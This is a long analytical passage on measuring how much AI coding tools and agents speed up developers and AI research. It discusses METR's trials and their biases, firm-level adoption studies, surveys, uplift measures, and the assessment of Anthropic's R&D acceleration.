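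A rejected suggestion in the log doesn't show whether the AI failed at the task in the end. After rejecting a suggestion, developers sometimes gave up on the AI and sometimes changed the prompt and got what they wanted.

### When somebody else does the reviewing

The trial did not count the time colleagues spent writing reviews. If AI lets an author finish sooner by leaving more of the checking to a reviewer, the author's S improves, but the organisation may gain nothing. A study of whole companies can detect this, unlike a study of individual developers.

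In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity, to study 718 companies. The data covered about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, progress on assigned tasks and calendar appointments. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at companies that had just adopted a tool with changes at companies that had not yet adopted one.

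The companies chose when to adopt agents, so this was not a randomized trial. The comparison is fair only if early and late adopters would have changed in similar ways without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and small pilots delay adoption by different amounts, for reasons that have little to do with a company's growth. The results would still be misleading if companies tended to buy agents just as they started a big project.

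After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved changes to the code) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. With older AI assistants, which suggest code but do less on their own, the corresponding increases were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Completed work increased less, if at all. Chen and Stratton counted the issues that teams resolved, which happens once the code is in use, and found a small increase that could have been due to chance. For agents, their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether teams were taking on bigger issues, which would make the count understate the work done, they used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no evidence that the average had changed.

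With agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. If reviewers receive 23% more pull requests and each takes 10% longer to check (the 10% is illustrative), their workload rises by 35%. Unless they take time from other work, the extra code has to wait.

More code needed revision, which a longer queue alone would not explain. This suggests that the code was also worse, or at least harder to approve, so the agents' competence was a limit as well as the reviewers' time. But companies may still have gained something, since the data are compatible with an increase of several percent in finished work.

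MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a similar pattern in a second study, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More software reached popular app stores, without a matching increase in downloads or user reviews. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still carry out. A 30% increase in releases is a considerable benefit, but coding activity alone would have suggested a gain up to six times as large.

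### Agent workdays

Companies that use agents heavily have begun to publish how long their agents run compared with how long their people work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

A workday here is eight hours, so the figure means about 25 hours of agent running time per human workday. This is possible because one person can run several agents at once and leave them running overnight. In June 2026, the heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI regularly ran parallel agents for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day.

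The 3.1 measures running time, which corresponds to the waiting in the model. Waiting adds to elapsed time but doesn't show whether the agent succeeded, so the 3.1 doesn't mean that each researcher now does the work of four people. Suppose an agent runs for an hour on the two-hour task, with 30 minutes of overhead. If it succeeds, the person saves 90 minutes. If it fails, the person loses 30. Either way, the run adds one hour to the count. A new agent that did the same work twice as fast would be more useful, but it would halve the running time.

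The figure implies that a researcher who did nothing all day but prompt and review would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent running time. Anyone who also has meetings and reading to do would have less. At this ratio, people must be checking the work quickly, leaving some of it unchecked, or having other agents check it.

OpenAI publishes other evidence closer to a measure of benefit. Between January and July, agents' success rates generally rose on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine using an AI classifier. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These success rates therefore don't estimate p for an agent working alone, and the interventions belong in d. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of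 activity.

Counting finished work would avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change that the project had accepted. The estimate exceeded 24 hours on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed. Failed attempts and slow agents inflate running time but not this measure. In the terms of the model, it is an estimate of h for work that passed review. To turn it into a time saving, you would also need to know how long the contributors and their reviewers spent on each change, and whether anyone would have made it by hand.

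## How do familiarity with the work and skill with the tool change the result?

Familiarity with the work and skill with the tool have opposite effects on the result of a productivity trial. In the formula S = d/h − p, knowing the work raises S because it reduces h, the time the task takes by hand. Knowing the tool lowers S because it reduces the overhead d and increases the success rate p.

Suppose the two-hour task and the 40-minute task from the earlier example are really the same task. A newcomer to the project needs two hours for it, and a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code and decide what goes into it, needs 40 minutes. Suppose also that practice with the agent cuts the overhead from 30 minutes to 20 and raises the success rate from 0.4 to 0.5. The effect on working time is then:

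| Person | New to the agent (d = 30, p = 0.4) | Practised with the agent (d = 20, p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, 120 minutes by hand | −15% | −33% |
| Maintainer, 40 minutes by hand | +35% | 0% |

Practice helps the maintainer more than the newcomer, because a saving in overhead counts for more on a shorter task.

### Knowing the work

In the second half of the 2025 trial, developers rated their experience with each issue's type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert), and their need for documentation and searching from 1 (extensive) to 3 (could do it all from memory). Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on issues that developers rated 4 or 5 for experience, and on issues for which they needed few references.

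To compare such groups, the researchers extended their regression:

log T = α + β₁·A + β₂·X + β₃·(A·X) + δ·log F + ε

X is 1 for familiar tasks and 0 for unfamiliar ones. The other symbols are as defined before. The effect of allowing AI is e^β₁ − 1 on unfamiliar tasks and e^(β₁+β₃) − 1 on familiar ones, so β₃ measures how much familiarity changes the effect.

The developers' comments also suggest that AI helps more when the work is less familiar. One had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a change) and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another learned from Cursor that their own project already contained a useful test function. But a developer who maintained a very specialised part of a project saw no way for the agent to do better there.

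Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence and strongly caution against relying on any single comparison between subgroups. Estimates for subgroups are imprecise because the groups are small. Splitting half of the 246 tasks into two groups leaves about 60 in each, a quarter of the data, which makes the confidence interval about twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. By this rough calculation, a group with a measured slowdown of 19% would have an interval of about −13% to +62%.

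Nobody randomly assigned familiarity, either. The tasks a developer knows best may be deep in the project, where an AI model does worst. In that case, the larger slowdown would reflect a lower p as well as a lower h.

Unwritten knowledge of a project makes the maintainer faster, and the AI's work is worse without it. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't pick the right place to make a change. Agents working alone can have the same problem. METR (2025) installed the necessary software before testing agents on issues from the trial's projects, but brief issue descriptions could still have left out context that a maintainer would have.

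### The same fix in 5 minutes or 81

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a small experiment that gives an idea of how much knowing a project can matter. It used real issues from one of METR's internal repositories and compared how long they took the repository's maintainers and outside contractors, who were skilled professionals but had never worked on this code.

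Only four issues have times for both groups. The maintainers took 5 minutes each on three of them, and the contractors took 69, 81 and 93. On the fourth, the maintainers took 20 minutes and a contractor took 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before the project could adopt it. The contractors were between 5 and 18 times slower. They often had to learn about tools and techniques that the maintainers used every day.

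Knowing the code made much less difference to the time spent judging an agent's work. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to score a submission, and contractors needed 8. If this checking were the only overhead on the issue that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, the agent would save the contractor time if it succeeded more than about 10% of the time (8 ÷ 81), but would have to succeed more than 70% of the time (3.5 ÷ 5) to help the maintainer. The 70% threshold is probably too high, because easy issues were quicker to score than average. Even so, familiarity seems to reduce the time the work takes much more than the overhead, which is why it raises d/h.

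In an autonomous test, the same agent can also look strong or weak depending on which human it is compared with. Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should usually succeed at a 5-minute task and usually fail at a 93-minute one. One of the issues involved adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. o1 failed it in all eight attempts. This failure is surprising if the task's length is measured by the maintainer's time, but expected if it is measured by the contractor's.

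Across the issues, the contractors' times predicted the agents' success reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons correspond better to the labour of someone with little context. With so few issues, the match could be partly luck, especially since the contractors and agents struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

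The right comparison depends on who would otherwise do the work. The 81 minutes is relevant to a company choosing between an agent and a freelancer, and the 5 minutes to a maintainer deciding whether to delegate. General skill also matters and can have the opposite effect. METR's contractors were probably better programmers than average, which would make tasks that need little context look shorter than they are for most people.

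### Knowing the tool

In the 2025 trial, 93% of the developers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them live training and checked that they could get Cursor to edit files, accept its changes and undo them.

Becker and colleagues found little sign that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Developers with and without earlier Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed issues each developer completed made little difference, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

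These checks are better at ruling out a lack of basic skills than a lack of expertise. Developers completed an average of between eight and nine AI-allowed issues each, so leaving out eight per developer removes most of the data and gives a lot of weight to the few who completed the most issues. At about two hours per issue, a typical developer also got fewer than 20 hours of practice during the trial.

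The estimated time saving from AI was roughly zero for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, which removed an earlier hint that much longer practice helped. The first version of the paper reported that the one developer in this group had been about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, so adding their issues to the group erased the estimated saving.

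### The argument about practice

Before that correction, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, had cited the first developer's result in support of a different reading of the trial. He thought that people have to learn much more than they expect before they get a real benefit from AI, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning.

Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied that some earlier studies had found time savings among people with similar or less experience of their tools. Inexperience alone therefore can't explain why METR's result was different. This is a good reply to the claim that inexperience was the main cause, but accepting suggestions from an early version of GitHub Copilot probably takes less skill than directing an agent through a million lines of code.

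Rush also pointed out that, before anyone knew the result, most outside reviewers who worried about experience meant experience with prompting, which over 90% of the developers had. But he agreed that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, and that the trial could provide little evidence about them.

In the comments on a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a statistical adviser to METR's trial noted that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better as Cursor users. These developers also wrongly thought that AI was saving them time, so their self-ratings are weak evidence. METR staff who watched the recordings also judged them to be reasonable users, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

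The same commenter considered knowing when not to use AI part of the skill, and the slowdown suggests that the developers lacked it. But people can learn this from practice only if they can tell whether AI has saved them time. These developers could not, so timing their work might have helped them more than another hundred hours with Cursor.

Another commenter argued that part of the skill is preparing a project for AI, for example by writing down its conventions where the agent will always read them. Timed tasks discourage this preparation. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong describes repeatedly fixing the same small violations of the project's style. Stored instructions would have prevented much of this, but the participant had been too lazy to write them.

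Suppose writing such instructions takes an hour and saves five minutes of cleaning on each later task. After 12 tasks, the instructions have saved as much time as they took to write. A developer with eight or nine AI-allowed tasks in the trial would lose time by writing them, but someone who planned to use the agent for a year would benefit from writing them on the first day. A short trial can therefore understate what the same person would achieve with the same tool in the long run.

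Recruiting only heavy users of AI would not solve the problem, because people who rely on AI may become worse at working without it, as Rush and his colleagues warn. If the maintainer in the table had got out of practice and now needed 50 minutes by hand instead of 40, the slowdown for someone new to the agent would fall from 35% to 20%. AI would look more useful only because the maintainer had become slower without it.

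Ten of the original developers took part in METR's follow-up trial, which began in August 2025. METR estimated that AI now cut their time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. They had probably gained practice since the first trial, but they also had better models and more capable agents, and some developers were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The change therefore doesn't show how much practice contributed.

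### Regular Copilot users try an agent

A study from the same months as the 2025 trial found that people could benefit from an agent the first time they used one. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Each student worked on similar problems for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the order of the tools randomised. Some problems involved collecting and analysing data from the web, and others involved fixing bugs or adding features in large projects such as matplotlib, a charting library.

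The students solved 25% of the problems correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = 0.02). On the problems they got right, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes working with Copilot and 12.5 minutes working with the agent. The agent did not shorten the total time, however, which averaged 27.9 minutes including the time the agent spent working.

These times cover only correct solutions, of which there were probably about 5 with Copilot and 12 with the agent. The students solved the data-analysis problems only when they had the agent, so the two averages come from different mixes of problems. If those problems were harder than the rest, the comparison understates how much time the agent saved.

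The result suggests that agents are useful to beginners, and it fits the idea that they help most when the person doesn't know the work. When the students used Copilot, they spent much of their time installing the software needed to run the code, whereas the agent did this for them. A maintainer's computer is already set up, so a maintainer wouldn't save that time. One student was pleased to have added a feature to matplotlib without knowing how its code was organised, but someone who has worked on matplotlib for five years wouldn't need that help.

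Chen and colleagues compared an agent with Copilot, so their study did not measure people working without AI. It also can't show what practised agent users would have achieved. Most of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and they tended to prefer to keep using Copilot. On a project they had to maintain, their poorer understanding of the agent's output might have slowed them down later.

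### Projects that had already used AI

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that open-source projects with earlier AI experience gained less from adopting an agent than projects without it. One might expect the reverse if such experience makes people better at using agents. The researchers identified 401 repositories where an agent was the first visible AI tool, and 117 that already had settings files for AI-assisted editors such as Cursor. They compared each group's activity with that of similar repositories that had never adopted an agent or had not yet done so.

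After adoption, commits rose by 36% in the first group and 3% in the second. Lines of added code rose by 77% in the first group and fell by 6% in the second. The standard errors imply 95% intervals for the change in commits of about +23% to +51% in the first group and −14% to +23% in the second, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The first group's gain combines the effect of an agent with the effect of using AI at all, while the second group's baseline already included any benefit from its earlier tools. As in the maintainer's case, a better baseline left less room for improvement, so the second group's smaller gain doesn't mean that experience with AI makes agents less useful.

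Projects with earlier AI use also had over five times as many stars (a measure of popularity on GitHub) and three times as many pull requests on average, so they may have reviewed contributions more strictly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the adopting repositories differed somewhat from the comparison repositories before adoption, which weakens the case that agents caused the later changes.

The classification is also rough, because a settings file shows that somebody prepared the project for AI but not how skilled its contributors were, and people can use AI without leaving such a file. Commits and lines of code don't measure time saved. The code became harder to follow in both groups, with a standard complexity score rising by 35% in the first and 43% in the second. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience had taught these teams to keep an agent's code simple.

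### Telling a weak tool from an unpractised user

Suppose a new trial finds that an agent saves no time. The agent may be weak, or the participants may not know how to use it, and the total times can be identical in both cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to record several things for each task:

- how long the person expects it to take by hand and how well they know that kind of work, before the coin flip
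- how many hours they have used this particular tool, taken from its logs where possible, since one misremembered figure was enough to remove the apparent benefit of long practice in 2025
- what stored instructions and other preparation the agent has, and how long these took to write
- how many minutes go into prompting, checking and redoing work, and whether the agent's first attempt was acceptable

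With these records, researchers can estimate d, h and p separately instead of only their combined effect. A low p would still be ambiguous, because a poor prompt and a poor agent can produce the same bad code. To distinguish the two, researchers could give a sample of the failed tasks to a highly practised user, with the same agent, starting code and reviewer. This expert should also receive the original user's notes about the project, since otherwise a failure might reflect missing knowledge of the code. The agent was capable of any task the expert completes with it, and better technique probably would not have helped with the rest.

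Researchers would have to assign practice at random to measure its value. People who have already spent hundreds of hours with an agent probably chose to because it suited them or their work. A trial could give half its participants 100 hours of paid practice before the measured tasks begin. It should also time everyone on a few tasks without AI before and after this period, in case the practice makes them slower at working unaided.

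## Why has it become hard to compare work with and without AI?

To measure how much time AI saves, researchers need people who will do some of their work without it. By late 2025 many programmers were unwilling to, which undermined METR's attempt to repeat its 2025 trial.

The follow-up trial began in August 2025 with a similar design. The 57 participants had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten had taken part in the original trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then, open-source developers were increasingly using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

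The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −38% to +9%. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from −15% to +9%. METR (2026) published these figures in February, warning that they were unreliable and probably understated AI's benefit.

### How each problem biases the estimate

A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit them and keep them in the trial. One participant compared working by hand to walking across a city after being used to taking an Uber. Developers who refuse to take part probably expect more from AI than those who agree. If they are right, the trial is missing the developers AI helps most, and its estimate of the time AI saves is too low.

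Between 30% and 50% of participants also told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would cut eight of them to 95 minutes and the other two to 20, saving 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

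Withholding tasks has this effect only if developers can tell where AI helps. The 2025 trial suggested that they can to some extent, though they overestimate the benefit. AI would therefore probably have saved more time on the withheld tasks than on the rest, though perhaps much less than the developers expected.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This probably made developers less willing to join and to submit tasks they disliked doing by hand, which would also make the measured saving too small. METR believes, based on its interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals. But it changed the pay for everyone at once, so it can't tell from the data how many people would have taken part at the old rate.

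Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Suppose a developer has one short task and one long task to do with AI, and a similar pair to do without it. The short tasks take 60 minutes by hand and 50 with AI, and the long ones take 300 by hand and 100 with AI. AI then reduces the average time from 180 minutes to 75, or by 58%. If the developer abandons the long task when AI is forbidden, the comparison becomes 60 minutes against 75, and AI appears to cause a 25% slowdown. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take would correct part of this error, but not if they gave up because a task turned out to be harder than they expected.

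Timing errors could bias the result either way. If someone counts an hour of unrelated work they did while an agent was running, the work with AI looks slower than it was. If they leave out the minutes they spent checking on the agent and remembering what they had asked it to do, the work looks faster than it was. When several agents run at once, even a careful person may not know which task a given minute belongs to.

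Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If AI led them to write more tests, some of their time went into useful extra work, and comparing times understates AI's benefit. If AI led them to accept worse code, the comparison overstates the benefit.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers. It notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. But the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for predicting how other people will work in a year or two.

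### Neither a confirmed slowdown nor an established gain

METR's follow-up changed the estimate for the original group from 19% more time to 18% less, but some readers took it to confirm the 2025 result. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, states that the follow-up left the estimate for that group "essentially unchanged". METR's wording may have caused some of the confusion, because it reported "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown.

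The change is also fairly large compared with the uncertainty. On the logarithmic scale that METR used in 2025, the two estimates are about 0.37 apart, and their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.16 for the difference. If the two trials were independent, chance alone would produce a change this large only about 2% of the time. This rough calculation can't show that better AI caused the change, because the pay and the choice of tasks also changed, and only 10 of the original 16 developers came back.

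The trial did not establish an 18% gain either. That figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes both no effect and a 9% slowdown. The much larger group of new recruits saved only 4%. Combining the two groups, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a saving of about 6%, with an interval from roughly a 16% saving to a 5% slowdown. These intervals cover only chance variation and don't account for the developers and tasks that never entered the trial, so the true saving could be well outside them.

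METR's belief that AI had become more helpful by early 2026 therefore relies mainly on conversations with participants, not on the trial's data.

A shorter, better-paid trial might help, since more people might give up AI for a week than for several months. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, because they would risk losing AI completely. The result would also be less precise, because some programmers work much faster than others. This difference largely cancels out when the same person works both with and without AI, but with 57 developers split into two groups, a few unusually fast people in one group could change the result. Giving everyone the same task would prevent them from withholding tasks, but the researchers would have to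 choose one that resembles real work.

### AI also changes which tasks people do

Even if everyone cooperated, comparing task times would miss part of AI's effect. People who have AI do more of the work it makes easier, and some developers in the follow-up trial said that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted. How much more productive they are therefore depends on which tasks you compare.

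In a May 2026 note on this problem, METR distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks covers the tasks people would choose without AI, and is the time those tasks take by hand divided by the time they take with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose when they have AI. Uplift in value is how many times more value people produce with AI once they can rearrange their work.

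In METR's example, an engineer with an eight-hour day writes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

- The old tasks took 8 hours and would now take 6, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or 33%.
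- The new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or 50%.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, so the uplift in value is about 41%.

On the scale of S, the 33% uplift corresponds to 25% less time, and the 50% uplift to 33% less. The order of the three results is not a coincidence. Under certain assumptions,

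uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

With AI, the old mix takes only 6 hours, so in 8 hours the engineer could do a third more of everything and produce a third more value. If they choose a different mix, it must be worth at least that much, so value rises by at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in 8 hours, but chose the old mix. The old mix must therefore be worth at least two thirds as much as the new one, so value rises by at most 50%.

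This argument assumes that the engineer knows how much AI speeds up each task and divides the day to produce as much value as possible. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value. The proof, in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), adapts a classic result about price indices. Economists measuring the cost of living have a similar problem, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper.

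The developers in the 2025 trial did not satisfy the first assumption, because they were wrong about AI's effect on their speed. A mistake like this can reverse the order. Suppose AI lengthens a pull request from an hour to 75 minutes, but the engineer believes it helps and spends six of the eight hours on pull requests. They finish 4.8 pull requests and two documents. The uplift on old tasks is −11%, the uplift on new tasks is −15%, and value falls by 23%, with more of that loss coming from the engineer's mistaken belief than from the slowdown itself.

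The measures differ more when AI has a larger effect. Suppose AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, while a document still takes an hour. METR then calculates an uplift of 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

The gap is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of personal apps, which one of them started building when Claude Code could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now took minutes, so the uplift on new tasks was enormous. But he hadn't thought such apps worth the effort even when earlier AI tools made them quicker to build, so they were probably not worth much to him, and the two researchers consider the real gain modest.

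### What each kind of trial would find

If researchers studied many people like METR's engineer, different designs would give very different results, even with perfect data:

| What researchers measure | Apparent gain |
|---|---|
| Time per task, on tasks people would have chosen without AI | 33% |
| Time per task, on tasks people chose because they had AI | 50% |
| Number of pull requests, with AI randomly given to some people | 100% |
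| Value of all the work, with AI randomly given to some people | 41% |

METR's trials measured time per task, and developers chose the tasks before knowing whether they could use AI. METR thinks the mix of tasks they chose was probably somewhere between what they worked on before AI and what they work on with it. In early 2025 developers didn't seem to be changing their work much because of AI, so the difference between the old and new mixes mattered little. It mattered more by late 2025. Some developers withheld the tasks most suited to AI, which moved the sample back towards the old mix, so it no longer represented their actual work.

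A set exercise, such as the toy web server that Peng and colleagues gave their freelancers, measures uplift on a task the researchers chose. It estimates uplift on the work programmers did before AI only if that work consisted of similar exercises. Cui and colleagues left people free to rearrange their work and counted pull requests. Their count includes the effect of changing tasks, but it can overstate the gain in value, as it does in the table, if people write more pull requests but do less other work.

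A trial that gave AI to some people and not others, then measured the value of all their work, would come closest to what an employer wants to know. But it would need a group working without AI, which is now hard to recruit, and someone would have to value each person's work.

### Usage data as a substitute

Studying records of ordinary work doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but without random assignment researchers can't easily tell what AI caused. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft developers, cites earlier research that inferred AI use from traces in public code. Some of these studies found no effect, some found large gains that faded after a few months, and one found up to 40% more merged pull requests. Differences between the projects could explain part of this range, and the methods probably explain some too.

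Companies that sell AI can also study what people ask it to do. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They calculated that Claude shortens tasks by 80% when people use it, and that people regularly use it for kinds of work that account for about 11% of wages. METR objects that the 80% applies only to the requests people brought to Claude. Someone who gets a paragraph translated in a fifth of the time may still have to translate a contract almost entirely by hand, although both tasks belong to the same category. People also bring Claude the tasks it does best. For both reasons, the 17% is probably too high.

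Output is also hard to compare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are cheap, and researchers can use them to ask directly about value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked three questions about value. One was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. Another was how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was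 3 times.

METR had expected the answer about speed to be higher, because people probably think about the tasks they do now, including Cadillac tasks. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI did nothing for the other 90% of the week, the average speed-up would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, though the website might be worth very little.

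The greater difficulty is that people may misjudge how much AI helps them. The developers in the 2025 trial thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but their real speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents to the 2026 survey overestimated by the same factor, the real change in value would be between a 6% loss and a 34% gain.

This only illustrates how much the answer depends on self-knowledge. The survey covered different people with much better tools and asked about value, while the trial measured time. People can also err in the other direction, as Peng and colleagues' freelancers did.

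One of the survey's results gives a fairly direct reason to distrust respondents' estimates of how much AI helps them. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR was running its first trial at that time, and the developers in it expected AI to help them by about the same amount, but it slowed them down. The survey's respondents may have had work better suited to AI, but their belief that AI was helping is not evidence of that.

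METR also examined seven people who gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two questions about value. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier errors, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected.

The sample isn't representative. METR found many respondents through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. People with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer. METR checked whether each person's answers agreed with one another and removed ten of the original 359 respondents, but this check can't detect answers that are consistent but wrong.

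Asking people how much money AI is worth to them might produce more careful answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and partly because it used an AI model to guess people's salaries. METR suggests that a future survey could take AI away from some respondents for a month and pay them the amount they had asked for. Respondents would then have a reason to think about their answers, but any who refused to give up AI would be missing from the data, as in the trial.

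### Measuring acceleration inside Anthropic

AI developers have particular reason to track uplift, because AI that speeds up AI research could produce better AI sooner. They have often relied on polls of their own staff. METR reviewed one such poll, which Anthropic cited in a February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

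Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos, had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, on a straightforward reading, AI would be as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, at four times the normal speed. Redwood thought this very unlikely. If meetings take up a fifth of the week and AI does nothing to shorten them, AI would have to make everything else 16 times as fast for the same week's work to take a quarter of the time.

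From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast the models had improved between March 2024 and October 2025, rather than running a trial. METR's best estimate was that progress on well-specified tasks was now about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

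The main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Its models may also be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

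A trend like this can show that progress has accelerated without showing why. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That figure is a judgement, because METR had no comparison group working without AI, as a randomized trial would. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

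The interviews also contained a case of task substitution. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to one researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now they try far more ideas. Uplift on these new tasks could be very large, but their value depends on how many of the extra ideas work and whether there is enough computing power to test them.

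In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reported speedup may be compatible with progress that is only twice as fast.

She argues that better models come from both better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power keeps growing as before, labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Further improvements also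 become harder to find, so she puts the productivity uplift needed today at around ten times.

The result depends heavily on labour's share of algorithmic progress. If that share were two thirds instead of half, the initial requirement would fall from between four and nine times to between about three and five times. The figure of 12 from the Slack polls would then look much too high. It would also look much too high if staff were thinking of tasks they would never have attempted without AI.

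## How are agents tested alone, and what does the score mean?

Testing an agent alone avoids the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI for months. Evaluators still need people to work without AI, but only long enough to time each task, and they can reuse those times for every later model. METR combines these times with agents' pass rates to estimate time horizons, the best-known results of autonomous testing.

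### One test from start to finish

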